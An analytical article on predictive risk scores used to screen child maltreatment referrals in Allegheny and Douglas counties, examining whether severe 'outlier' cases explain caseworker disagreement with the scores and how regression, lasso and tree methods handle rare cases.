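# Risk scores and caseworker judgement in child welfare: do outlier cases explain the disagreement?

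## How reports of child maltreatment are screened and scored

Child protection agencies investigate suspected abuse and neglect of children. Most of their work begins with a referral, which is a report from someone such as a teacher, police officer, doctor or relative. Agencies don't investigate every referral, so a worker first decides which ones to investigate, a step called screening. Referrals chosen for investigation are screened in, and the rest are screened out. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the average American screen-in rate as 54.5% in 2019.

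Some agencies now give screeners a risk score from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past records to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a child's removal from home. Two of the best documented tools are American. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, introduced the Douglas County Decision Aide (DCDA) in February 2019. Researchers at Auckland University of Technology led the development of both, and two of the three authors just named worked on the AFST. Caseworkers often decide against such scores. One explanation is that the most severe cases are statistical outliers, which models handle badly and caseworkers care about most. Whether this explanation is right depends a good deal on which cases receive scores.

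### From the hotline call to the court

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh calls a hotline to report that a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. State staff first decide which of two legal classes the referral belongs to. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, while General Protective Services (GPS) referrals mostly allege neglect. The county must investigate every CPS referral, but its staff can choose whether to investigate a GPS referral like the teacher's. The AFST scores both classes, but the score can affect whether the county investigates only for GPS referrals.

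GPS is the larger class, with 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of reports from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS). Its allegations are also much milder. In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed, 64% of CPS referrals alleged physical maltreatment and 18% alleged sexual abuse or exploitation, compared with 9% and 2% of GPS referrals. Most reports of violence against a child are therefore CPS referrals, which screeners cannot turn down.

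When a teacher calls to report a concern, a screener takes down the details and looks the family up in the county's data warehouse, which links child welfare records with those of the jail, the juvenile probation office, mental health services and others. The screener rates the child's risk and safety, runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), and makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes. In some cases, such as when the allegations affect a child aged three or younger, a worker first makes a visit, known as a field screen. Otherwise, nobody from the agency has seen the child before the supervisor decides, so the decision rests on the caller's account and the county's records.

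If the supervisor screens the referral in, an investigator in a regional office visits the home, speaks to teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. The law allows 60 days for this. The investigator and a second supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which can mean services for the family or continued monitoring. Only a court can order placement, which is the removal of the child into foster or other out-of-home care.

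Screeners let through 44% of the GPS referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, and 9% of those led to a removal within three months. The removal rate for all GPS referrals, including those screened out, was 5.4%, compared with 5.3% for CPS. Removal therefore follows reports of neglect (GPS) about as often as reports of abuse (CPS), which matters for any model trained on removals.

Screeners hardly ever find out how a case ended. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the exception is the very rare case in which a child dies or nearly dies, when staff may hear that they screened out a child in danger. Almost all the feedback they get therefore comes from the most extreme cases.

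Douglas County instead sends about 85% of its referrals to a "RED Team" (for "read, evaluate, direct") of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers. The team meets in the morning, discusses the previous day's referrals using a set of semi-structured questions, and decides by consensus. To screen out a child under six, the team needs another supervisor's agreement. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports that the county historically screened out 30% to 40% of all referrals.

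### Judgement and checklists

Anyone who screens a referral is making a forecast, and psychologists have argued for about eighty years over whether people or formulas forecast human behaviour better. In clinical judgement, an experienced professional weighs up the case as a whole. An actuarial method combines a fixed set of facts using a fixed rule derived from the outcomes of past cases. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed sixteen studies of professionals in human services, and in all but one the actuarial predictions roughly matched or beat the clinicians'. Later, larger reviews reached similar conclusions. *Better Decisions for Children with “Big Data”* (Coulthard, Mallett and Taylor, 2020), which favours greater use of such methods in child protection, lists the psychologist Robyn Dawes's explanations for why people do worse. He argued that people tire, rely on recent experience,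 are swayed by the order in which they hear things, and have known only a small and unrepresentative set of cases. The general finding is solid, but it concerns averages over many cases, and a method that is more accurate on average can still do badly on a particular sort of case.

Child welfare agencies first met this debate through checklists. Some are consensus tools, which list what experts agree a worker should consider. Others are actuarial tools, whose items and points come from data, and these have predicted better in direct comparisons. In the risk assessment from Structured Decision Making (SDM), the best-known system in American child welfare, a worker answers a short set of questions about the family and adds up the points. The total places the family at low, moderate, high or very high risk. What agencies let workers do with the result seems to matter as much as the form. An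 early review by Sawyer, summarised by Coulthard and colleagues, found that predictions were most accurate when tools governed both how information was collected and how it was combined, and less accurate when professionals then adjusted the score.

### Linked records, a target and a set of weights

A predictive risk model doesn't require anyone to fill in a form, because the software uses records that public agencies already keep. To build Version 2 of the AFST, the researchers took 82,211 past records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child on each referral. To each record they attached 451 variables describing what the county could have known on the day of the call, including the ages of the people involved, earlier referrals and placements, the months a parent had spent in the county jail, and the mother's age when the child was born. They then added the target, which is whether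 the child went into placement within two years.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the known outcomes. For Version 2 and for the DCDA the form is a logistic regression, in which the estimated probability of placement is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)).

Each x is a variable and each b is its weight. A positive weight raises the estimate and a negative one lowers it. The fitting method, the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, which left 126 variables in Version 2. The researchers fitted the weights on 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%. They used only children whose referrals the county had screened in, because the model estimates how likely placement is if the county investigates.

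The model predicts placement because the outcomes an agency would rather predict, death and serious injury, are too rare. Allegheny County DHS could find only 21 children who had been the subject of a referral between April 2010 and February 2015 and who died or came close to it from maltreatment more than 50 days later, far too few to fit a model to. (Screeners had turned away ten of the 21, so a referral can look minor and still come before a catastrophe.) Official findings of maltreatment were also unsuitable, since they have no very meaningful definition for GPS referrals. Placement is fairly common and the county records it reliably. DHS also argues that it is reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. But the agency's own investigation brings most families before the judge, and the Version 2 report concedes that a model of this kind may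 be predicting how the system responds and not the underlying danger. The county's public web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, which is inaccurate because the outcome in the training data is removal.

The table sets out what goes into each tool, following the methodology reports of Allegheny County DHS and Vaithianathan and colleagues.

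| | AFST Version 1 | AFST Version 2 | DCDA (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | August 2016 to November 2018 | From December 2018; Version 3 followed in July 2019 | From February 2019 |
| Target | Placement within two years if screened in; another referral within two years if screened out | Placement within two years if screened in | Placement within two years if screened in |
| Main records | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health, public benefits | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, some behavioural health, births | State child welfare records, public benefits |
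| Current allegation | Not a predictor | Category only | Not a predictor, though the number and roles of the people on the referral are |

Version 1 showed screeners the higher of its two predictions. DHS dropped the prediction of another referral partly because a high score could simply reflect a custody dispute in which the same people keep calling about the same thing.

The last row of the table bears most on disagreement between screeners and scores. Screeners in Allegheny had always relied heavily on the allegation, but Version 1 deliberately left it out because the designers wanted a measure of long-term risk to set beside the screener's reading of the present crisis. Trainers in both counties told staff that the scores reflected nothing about the current allegations. Version 2 added, at the screening staff's request, yes-or-no indicators for whether the referral alleges physical maltreatment,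 sexual abuse, truancy, caregiver substance abuse and so on. A slap and a fractured skull trigger the same indicator if both are reported as physical maltreatment. None of the three models in the table uses the caller's description of what happened. A screener's judgement can therefore differ from the score even when the family is not an outlier, because the two are based on different facts.

### Reading a score from 1 to 20

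The software ranks the estimates of the probability p and divides the ranking into 20 equal-sized bands. A score of 20 means the child's estimate is in the highest 5%, and a score of 1 means it is in the lowest 5%. Workers see this score but not p. Because the score is a rank, it does not show how likely placement is, and a score of 20 does not mean a child is twice as likely to enter placement as one who scores 10.

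In the test data for Version 2 of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), around 55% of the children who scored 20, the highest score, went into placement within two years. When Vaithianathan and colleagues scored past referrals from Douglas County, they found that teams had screened in 46% of the children who scored 1, and that only 0.3% of those children later entered placement. The teams had also screened out over 40% of the children who scored 20, and 27% of these were referred again and went into placement within two years. The Allegheny and Douglas County figures for a score of 20 are not directly comparable, because the first covers children who were investigated, whereas the second covers children who were screened out.

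A score also depends on the population used for the ranking. The DCDA's bands are based on the whole of greater Denver. Families in Douglas County are typically at lower risk than families elsewhere in the area, so low scores are more common there than one in twenty.

The model scores every child on a referral, but the worker sees only the highest score. The average referral includes more than two children, so a referral is more likely to show a high score than a single child is to receive one. The scale is built so that 15% of children score 18 to 20, but 24% of Allegheny's referrals met the Version 2 rule for high risk, which requires a score in that range.

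The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen child who went into placement had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. The first reported AUC for Version 1 was about 76%, but siblings could be split between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it, which made the test too easy. Allegheny County DHS later gave the figure as 70%. Version 2, which corrected this error, reached 76%.

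DHS compared Version 1 with a checklist, SDM, using results from a Californian validation study. Of the 7% of children rated riskiest by each tool, 36% went into placement in Allegheny and 13% in California. This favours the model, but the comparison is rough. The Californian researchers followed families for 18 months instead of two years, removals were rarer in their sample overall (5% against 9%), and the Allegheny figures come from the same flawed test split.

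### When the worker sees the score

Allegheny attaches rules to the extreme scores. Under Version 1, a high enough placement score triggered a "mandatory screen-in" alert. DHS set the threshold to catch as many deaths and near-deaths as possible. Supervisors could overrule the alert, and did so in more than a third of cases. Version 2 replaced the alert with two protocols. If the highest score is above 17 and any child on the referral is 16 or younger, the high-risk protocol makes investigation the default, and a supervisor who disagrees must give reasons in writing. If the highest score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the low-risk protocol recommends screening out, but a decision to investigate doesn't need a supervisor's approval. Under either protocol, the screener sees the protocol's name but not the score. The low-risk protocol covered just 4% of referrals at first. Rittenhouse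 and colleagues note that in October 2019 the county extended it to scores of 12 or less where every child is at least seven.

For the remaining referrals, 72% under the original Version 2 rules, the screener sees a number on a coloured bar and there is no default. These mid-range scores may have little influence in practice. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers disregarded them and paid attention to the very high and very low ones.

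Douglas County ran a four-week trial to decide when teams should see the score. At first, teams saw it before discussing a referral, and later only after making a preliminary decision. Staff had worried that a team that saw a high score at the outset would screen the child in without further thought. The county chose the second approach, so a RED Team now discusses the referral and reaches a decision before seeing the score, and may then change that decision. In Allegheny, the screener has also read the allegations by the time the score appears but has not yet made a recommendation, so the score can influence the initial recommendation. Investigators in both counties work without the score.

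The DCDA is also limited by the state's computer system, which matches new referrals to existing records overnight, so a score is available only on the following day. Referrals that need an immediate response cannot wait that long, and they skip the RED Team altogether. These referrals usually allege a serious injury or an immediate threat, or concern a child under five. Douglas County therefore usually acts on grave allegations before anyone consults a score, much as in Pennsylvania, where the law sends abuse reports straight to an investigator.

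## The claim that outlier cases explain the disagreement

The outlier explanation traces the disagreement between caseworkers and scores to the way statistical models learn. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. Researchers fit a model to thousands of past cases, most of them ordinary, so the model does best on ordinary cases.
2. The severest maltreatment, the kind that kills a child or puts one in hospital, is not ordinary.
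3. Agencies train caseworkers with the severest cases in mind, and the public blames caseworkers when one of those cases goes wrong.
4. Caseworkers and the model therefore part ways over the severest cases.
5. So the tool fails where failure costs most.

No single publication seems to make the whole argument. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) comes closest. It reviews 50 publications, 28 of which set out to predict future maltreatment, and offers outliers as "one possible reason" for the conflict between risk tools and caseworkers. In its account, which does not involve blame, the most severe cases of abuse and neglect are the statistical outliers, and regression models aimed at average outcomes do badly on them, while caseworkers often care about those cases more than the rest.

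Saxena and colleagues offer little support for the claim that outlier cases explain the disagreement. They cite a 1999 study of behaviour problems in adopted, foster and nonadopted children as evidence that severe cases are outliers, and a 2006 comparison of techniques for detecting outliers in data mining as evidence that outliers matter more to caseworkers. Neither title suggests research on caseworkers or severe maltreatment, and Saxena and colleagues did not test either claim in their review.

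Several risk tools include the severity of past abuse, yet in the same review Saxena and colleagues report that earlier research found little or no indication that severity is related to whether abuse recurs. This fits poorly with the outlier explanation because, if it is right, a family can have one terrible incident on file and only a moderate chance of another. A moderate score would then be a sound forecast, even if it looked absurd to the caseworker.

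### Blame and training

The part about blame comes from Coulthard and colleagues, who write mainly about English child protection. They argue that practitioners err on the side of caution when the stakes are high. They draw on research about the supervision of offenders, where staff know that people will look for failings after a serious offence. In two studies of reoffending tools, practitioners who changed a score usually raised it. Coulthard and colleagues expect the same in child protection, which would put more children into care than necessary.

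The death of a single child does change how agencies act. The rate of care applications in England doubled in the years after a toddler, Peter Connelly, died in the London borough of Haringey in 2007, and many observers trace the start of the rise to the intense media coverage of his death. Reason's *Can Big Data Help Save Abused Kids?*, a magazine feature sympathetic to predictive models, describes the same pattern in New York. After six-year-old Zymere Perkins died in 2016, the city appointed a new commissioner and made staff more accountable. A decade earlier, after the murder of seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown, the mayor had ordered the agency to reopen many files.

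But the effect varies between areas. Haringey's own care applications fell by a third between 2009 and 2017 (perhaps from a high point just after the scandal), while Sunderland's rose more than fivefold. Fear of blame should also push screeners towards investigating. Yet supervisors in Allegheny County overruled more than a third of the mandatory screen-in alerts, declining to investigate families the model had ranked among the highest risk. They would probably not have done so this often if their main fear was missing the next death.

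There is even less evidence that caseworkers' training focuses on the worst cases. Saxena and colleagues write that caseworkers generally have no training in statistical thinking and rely on experience and intuition, but that doesn't show that the training they do get focuses on those cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues provide better support for the outlier explanation, because they describe how Allegheny screeners get little feedback except about deaths and near-deaths.

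### Four meanings of "outlier"

The term "outlier" is loose in this argument. A case can be an outlier in at least four ways, and a model works much better on some kinds of outlier than on others.

A case may be an outlier because its recorded facts are unusual, such as forty earlier referrals or a father who has spent most of a decade in the county jail. Such a family lies far from the others in the data but needn't be hard to score, because in a logistic regression an extreme value pushes the estimate further in the direction of its weight. A family with an extreme history of referrals and placements will probably score 20. The main risk of error is in combinations of facts that rarely appear in past cases, because weights fitted to other combinations may not apply to them.

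A case may instead be an outlier because it had a rare outcome, such as a child's death from maltreatment, whatever the family's records look like. The small number of such deaths limits how much a model can learn about them, but it doesn't mean that the families looked different beforehand.

A case can also be an outlier because its outcome lies far from the prediction, a gap statisticians call the residual. Suppose a model gives a child a 0.3% chance of placement and a court then orders the child's removal. The residual is 1 − 0.003 = 0.997, about as large as it can be, but the case need not be severe. A lone parent may have fallen ill with no relative to care for the child. Now suppose a child with the same estimate dies at home without ever being placed. If the researchers keep the record and count it as "not placed", the residual is only −0.003, so the prediction counts as very accurate.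 A tool that predicts placement can therefore miss a death without the case being an outlier in this sense.

The remaining possibility is that the model was never given a decisive fact. The standard example of this problem comes from Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 review shaped the debate over judgement and formulas.

### The professor with the broken leg

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retell the story of a sociologist whose formula gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so the professor will obviously stay at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included them.

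Grove and Meehl accept that such facts may matter even though each one is rare. There may be many different ones, and together they could affect a sizeable group of people for whom the formula should be overridden. In child protection, such a fact could raise the risk, as when a violent former partner moved back in last night, or lower it, as when a grandmother has just taken over the children's care.

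Having conceded this, they turn on people who use the broken leg as a general excuse for ignoring formulas. Suppose that a person and a formula each make a yes-or-no forecast for every case. Where the two agree, they are right equally often. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share d of all cases, and the person is right in a share q of those, then

person's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d(2q − 1).

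If a person and a formula disagree on 20% of cases and the person is right in 60% of those, the person is right 4 percentage points more often overall. But people aren't generally more accurate than formulas. Of the 136 studies that Grove gathered, 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the person, even though in most of them the person had extra information. So in general people can't be right in more than half of the disagreements, and they must be treating too many cases as exceptions to the formula.

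They argue that the analogy fails because anyone can verify a broken leg and everyone knows what follows from it. The special circumstances that a parole board or a therapist cites against a formula seldom have either property.

Coulthard and colleagues bring together later evidence, some of it from child protection. When practitioners changed the result of California's Family Risk Assessment, an actuarial tool, its accuracy fell to chance. Coulthard and colleagues found one exception, a study in which practitioners improved the predictions by lowering the assessed risk of certain sexual offenders. They suggest that some of those offenders may have been terminally ill, which would make their cases very similar to the broken-leg example.

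However, Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument against overrides. Many disagreements, perhaps most, involve no special facts. People weigh ordinary facts differently from the formula, and they do so inconsistently. Suppose one disagreement in ten rests on a real broken leg, and the person is right in 90% of those but in only 40% of the others. Then q = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. The formula is right more often overall, but the person is right about nearly every broken leg, so banning overrides for special facts would reduce accuracy. In 1996 they knew of no study that had examined this, and they provisionally advised overriding seldom and only for clear-cut facts.

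The sum also gives every error equal weight, but no child protection agency would weigh a missed death the same as a needless home visit.

A dramatic fact is not always decisive. *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018) describes a Pittsburgh referral from November 2016. A preschool teacher reported that a three-year-old had described a man bleeding and shaking on the floor at home. The man, apparently her mother's boyfriend, had died of an overdose. The report fell short of the legal minimum for an investigation, and the screener was sceptical at first. The AFST, which did not then take the allegation into account, gave a score of 19, and the county investigated. The caseworker found food in the refrigerator and three children who said they had no worries about their mother's care. Two months later she learned that the mother had failed her three latest drug tests,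 and the county removed the children.

The removal doesn't prove the score right, because without the score there might have been no visit. The death on the floor was the one extraordinary thing in the referral, but it didn't cause the disagreement between the screener and the score. The county held records on the mother, the three children and their three fathers that would have taken the screener hours to find, and the software searched them in seconds.

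### Three claims about what severe cases do

The claim that outliers explain the disagreement could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that severe cases make up most of the disagreement, that they account for most of the harm it causes, or that they cause a general distrust of the tool.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases make up most disagreements | Most overrides concern grave allegations, or children who later suffer severe harm | Overrides are spread across ordinary referrals, or severe cases are too few to fill the gap |
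| Severe cases carry most of the cost | A few disagreements end in severe harm that following the caseworker would have prevented, and this harm outweighs all the other errors | Following the score would have prevented more of the severe harm, or the harm from needless investigations adds up to more |
| Severe cases cause general distrust | Caseworkers bring up missed deaths when they explain why they ignore scores, and rely on scores less after a publicised miss | Caseworkers accept the tool in principle and give other reasons for disagreeing |

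The claim that outlier cases are numerous enough to explain the disagreement is the easiest to check and the least likely to be true. Severe harm is rare, and under both Pennsylvania law and Douglas County's procedures, many of the gravest allegations go to an investigator whatever the score. Ordinary disagreements could also have simpler explanations. People weigh evidence inconsistently, as Grove and Meehl describe, and screeners are concerned with the present allegation, while the model forecasts two years ahead. Erin Dalton, an Allegheny official who helped to oversee the tool, described that concern to Hurley as part of a "very strong, dug-in culture" among screeners.

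The claim about harm could be true even if severe cases made up only one in a thousand disagreements. It is much harder to test, because investigations change outcomes. If a caseworker overrides a low score and the investigation saves the child, the records will show a low score and an unharmed child, and the override will look like a mistake. Agency records are therefore biased against the overrides that matter most to the outlier explanation. A trial that randomly assigned whether workers had the score would avoid some of this bias by comparing what happened to children in each group, but it would need to be enormous to detect a difference in deaths.

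Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues found no principled resistance to the DCDA in recorded discussions among Douglas County caseworkers. This counts against the claim, but only weakly, because the recordings began soon after the county introduced the tool, when there had been little time for a failure to be publicised and for distrust to develop.

### The right needle in a pile of needles

The outlier explanation assumes that the most severe cases look different from the rest. Rachel Berger, a paediatrician who directs the child-abuse research centre at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, gives a reason to doubt this. She led research for a federal commission on deaths from abuse and neglect, and she told Hurley that the task is less like finding a needle in a haystack than picking the right needle from a pile of needles. She said that all the children have risk factors and are "living in chaos".

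If Berger is right, the children who die are outliers only in their outcome, not in anything recorded beforehand. Their files look like those of thousands of other children reported to the same hotline. A model that missed them would do so because it could not tell them apart from other children at high risk, not because they were unusual, and a caseworker reading the same file would have much the same difficulty. There would then be no particular reason for the caseworker and the score to disagree about the cases that end worst.

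Some evidence about deaths fits her view. Richard Gelles, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reason that he and most other experts had expected to find physical violence building up to a killing, but the data showed a string of four, five or six neglect reports instead. Allegheny's screeners had also turned away ten of the 21 children who later died or nearly died, presumably because nothing in those referrals stood out. Neither piece of evidence is strong. Gelles was looking back from the deaths, and a great many families collect six neglect reports without a child dying. The Allegheny figure is based on only 21 children.

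Berger concludes in favour of predictive models because she thinks they bring objectivity to very subjective decisions. Her image only partly supports that conclusion. A score built from the records can pick out the pile, but it can't pick out the right needle if the others have the same records. Only a fact from outside the records, like the broken leg, could do that.

The two views predict different scores for children who later suffer severe harm. If the most severe cases are outliers in the recorded facts and models handle them badly, these children should have unusual records and erratic scores, many of them low. If Berger is right, most of these children should score high, and so should many children who come to no such harm.

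### The objection to building policy on rare deaths

Berger and the outlier explanation both give the most weight to cases in which a child dies. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that wants far fewer investigations and removals, objects to basing policy on such cases. NCCPR's *Understanding Child Abuse Fatalities*, updated in January 2026, cites the federal government's count of 1,990 deaths from maltreatment in 2022. Agencies had contact with more than 7.5 million children that year. Even if two-thirds of the children who died were among them, that would be about 1,327 deaths, or roughly one for every 5,650 children known to an agency.

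The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR) argues that the usual response to a child's death, more investigations and more removals, gives caseworkers more families to assess and less time for each, so they overlook more children in real danger. It says the extra families also suffer from the investigation itself, and some lose their children needlessly. The group cites a study of 13 years of data, covering more than 20,000 deaths, which found that removing more children did not reduce deaths and removing fewer did not increase them.

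That study seriously undermines the case for responding to a scandal by removing more children. It is less relevant to risk scores, because it concerns how many children agencies remove, while a score is meant to change which families they look at. NCCPR also maintains that when a child known to an agency dies, the reason is almost always that the investigation wasn't thorough enough. If Berger's "pile of needles" description is accurate, some of those children would have died even after a thorough investigation.

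The objection applies to the last step of the outlier explanation, that the tool fails where failure does the most harm. That step leaves out false alarms. Richard Wexler, NCCPR's executive director, points to these in Reason, citing an analysis of an early New Zealand model by the researcher Emily Keddell. Between 32% and 48% of the children the software ranked at the very highest risk turned out to have substantiated maltreatment, so more than half did not. Any rule that tells agencies to investigate whenever a death is conceivable will produce far more false alarms than it prevents deaths. Whether the false alarms do more harm in total depends on how much damage a needless investigation does, which NCCPR describes but does not measure.

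Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the researchers who built the AFST, accepts much of the criticism of child welfare investigations. More than a third of American children go through a maltreatment investigation before they turn 18, a figure she called "absolutely crazy" in Reason. She argued that so many investigations intrude on too many families and overwhelm agencies, which then can't identify the children who need protection. She thinks agencies can use a score to decide which families to leave alone. Wexler expects scores to increase intervention instead, because caseworkers will be afraid to go against a high one.

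## How learning methods treat rare and extreme cases

The outlier explanation starts from the statistical claim that a model fitted mostly to ordinary cases does best on ordinary cases. Learning methods differ a good deal in how they treat families whose recorded facts are extreme. Some are too sensitive to such families, so the stronger claim that machine learning ignores or discards outliers is not true in general. Rare outcomes, such as a child's death, are hard for every method to predict, and for people too.

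### Average loss

To fit a model, the software needs a measure of how wrong each prediction is, which statisticians call the loss. In logistic regression, the form of both AFST Version 2 and the DCDA, the loss for one child is

−ln(p) if the child went into placement, and −ln(1 − p) if not,

where p is the estimated probability of placement. The software searches for the weights that make the average loss over all past cases as small as possible.

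Surprising cases count heavily in that average. Suppose the model gives two children a 0.3% chance of placement, and one goes into placement while the other stays at home. The loss is about 5.8 for the first child and 0.003 for the second, so the first is about 1,900 times as large. A single outlier, meaning a case whose outcome is far from the prediction, therefore influences the fit far more than a single ordinary case.

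Extreme cases are too few to affect the fitted model much. Allegheny County DHS fitted Version 2 to 32,224 records. Suppose 21 of those records, the same number as the deaths and near-deaths the county could find, were for children who went into placement although the model gave each a 1% chance of it. Raising those estimates to 50% would cut the loss for each child from 4.6 to 0.7, but it would lower the overall average by only 0.0025. If the same change of weights added 0.003 to the loss of every other child, the average loss would rise, so the software would not make the change.

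That trade-off arises only when the unusual children's records look like other children's. If the 21 share a recorded fact that hardly any other child has, the software can give that fact a large weight and raise their estimates without changing most other children's. If their records resemble those of thousands of ordinary families, the software can't raise their estimates without raising the estimates for those families too. A rare kind of case is therefore learnable when its recorded facts are unusual and much harder to learn when only its outcome is, which is nearly the reverse of the assumption behind the outlier explanation.

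### One family can tilt the line

Some regressions have the opposite fault and respond too much to a single extreme case. Linear regression usually minimises squared error, so an error of 40 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 4. Suppose five invented families had 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 earlier referrals, and their children later spent 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days in care. The best-fitting line rises by 10 days per referral. If a sixth family is added with 40 earlier referrals, perhaps all from one hostile neighbour, and a child who spent no days in care, the best-fitting line falls by 0.7 days per referral.

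Thousands of ordinary cases would reduce the sixth family's influence, and a yes-or-no outcome can't be extreme. But in a model with hundreds of variables, many weights depend on only a handful of families, so one unusual family can still distort them. The result is overfitting, which a review of 15 articles on machine learning in child welfare (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023) describes as learning patterns in the training data that don't carry over to new data.

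Allegheny's test records show how much the choice of method can matter. As a baseline, the researchers fitted a plain logistic regression to the same data as the lasso. Its AUC was 64%, against 76% for the lasso. Of the referrals that the plain regression would have marked as low risk, 16.4% ended in placement, compared with 7.6% of those that the lasso would have marked as low risk. Vaithianathan and colleagues point out that plain regression gives a weight to every variable, whether or not it has any real bearing on the outcome.

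### When the lasso drops a rare fact

The lasso reduces overfitting by putting a price on every weight. Instead of the average loss alone, the software minimises

average loss + L × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|).

Here L is the penalty, which researchers usually choose by testing many values on data not used to fit the model. A variable gets a weight of exactly zero if it lowers the average loss by too little to offset the penalty. Since a rare fact improves the predictions for only a few children, one might expect the lasso to drop it, however informative it is.

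An invented example shows when that happens. To keep the algebra short, it uses a linear fit, with half the squared error as the loss, and two yes-or-no facts that are unrelated to each other. The rare fact is present in 0.2% of cases and raises the chance of placement by 60 percentage points. The common fact is present in 30% of cases and raises it by 5 points. If a fact is present in a share q of cases and raises the risk by d, its covariance with the outcome, a measure of how far the two vary together, is

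c = q(1 − q)d.

The lasso gives the fact a weight of (c − L) / q(1 − q) if c is greater than L, and zero otherwise. With no penalty, the weight is d.

For the rare fact, c = 0.002 × 0.998 × 0.60 = 0.0012. For the common one, c = 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0105. A penalty of 0.002 is larger than the first value and smaller than the second, so it removes the rare fact and keeps the common one with a weight of about 4 points.

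Researchers often standardise the variables first, dividing each by its standard deviation so that all have the same spread. For a yes-or-no fact the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.045 for the rare fact and 0.46 for the common one. Dividing the covariances by these gives 0.027 for the rare fact and 0.023 for the common one, so a penalty of 0.025 now drops the common fact and keeps the rare one.

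| | Rare fact | Common fact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 0.2% | 30% |
| True rise in risk | 60 points | 5 points |
| Covariance, unscaled | 0.0012 | 0.0105 |
| Weight when L = 0.002 | 0 | 4 points |
| Covariance, standardised | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Weight when L = 0.025, in original units | 4 points | 0 |

The rare fact stays in such a model, but with a fifteenth of its proper weight. Someone who saw it in the list of variables might wrongly conclude that it was fully weighted.

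Larsson and Wallin (2025) analyse the general case in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*. In one simulation, they gave 20 yes-or-no variables the same true effect but made some far more lopsided than others. Without scaling, the lasso consistently gave a weight of zero to the most lopsided variable, which had the same value in 99% of cases. Standardising the variables reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Dividing them by their variance removes it, but makes the estimated weights of rare facts very noisy.

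How much of this applies to a real tool depends on the penalty. Vaithianathan and colleagues fitted the DCDA with glmnet, a widely used free package that standardises variables by default, and chose a penalty of about 0.0009. In the invented example, a penalty that small would leave the rare fact with 58 of its 60 points. The comparison is rough because the DCDA is a logistic model with hundreds of overlapping variables, but it suggests that the lasso needn't discard rare facts in practice, provided that someone has recorded them. A researcher who knows that a rare fact matters can also use glmnet to set a lower penalty for that variable alone.

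No setting can make up for a lack of cases, though. A fact present in 0.2% of Allegheny's 32,224 training records would appear in about 64 of them, enough to estimate the placement rate to within roughly 12 percentage points either way. If it appeared in only five records, the margin would be more than 40 points. A large weight based on five records might reflect a real pattern or chance, so shrinking it is a reasonable precaution.

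### Leaves, caps and deletions

Random forests and XGBoost, the main alternatives both research teams tried, are built from decision trees. A tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child has had more than six earlier referrals, until each case lands in a final group called a leaf. In a random forest, each tree predicts the average outcome in the leaf where a new child lands, and the forest averages the predictions of many trees.

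Extreme values have little effect on decision trees. If a tree splits families by whether they have had more than five earlier referrals, for example, a family with 40 goes into the same group as a family with seven. But the minimum leaf size, the smallest number of records allowed in a final group, can cause a tree to average a rare case with less similar ones. For the DCDA's random forest, Vaithianathan and colleagues tried minimums of five and ten records and chose ten. Suppose the data contain only three families of some dangerous kind, and all three children went into placement. Their leaf must include at least seven other records. If it includes exactly seven, and one of those children also went into placement, the tree's prediction for the next such family is 40%, not 100%.

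Allegheny's version of XGBoost, by contrast, allowed a leaf to hold a single record, though each tree contributed only a little to the final estimate. The three methods treat unusual families quite differently but performed almost equally well overall, with AUCs of 75.8% for XGBoost, 76.3% for the random forest and 76.0% for the lasso.

Analysts sometimes delete records with extreme values, a practice known as trimming, when they suspect typing errors. The Allegheny researchers kept all the screened-in records, however unusual the family, and divided them between fitting and testing. But they left out the 36,410 records of screened-out children. This may have removed more of the most severe cases than trimming would have, because screeners had turned away ten of the 21 children who later died or nearly died.

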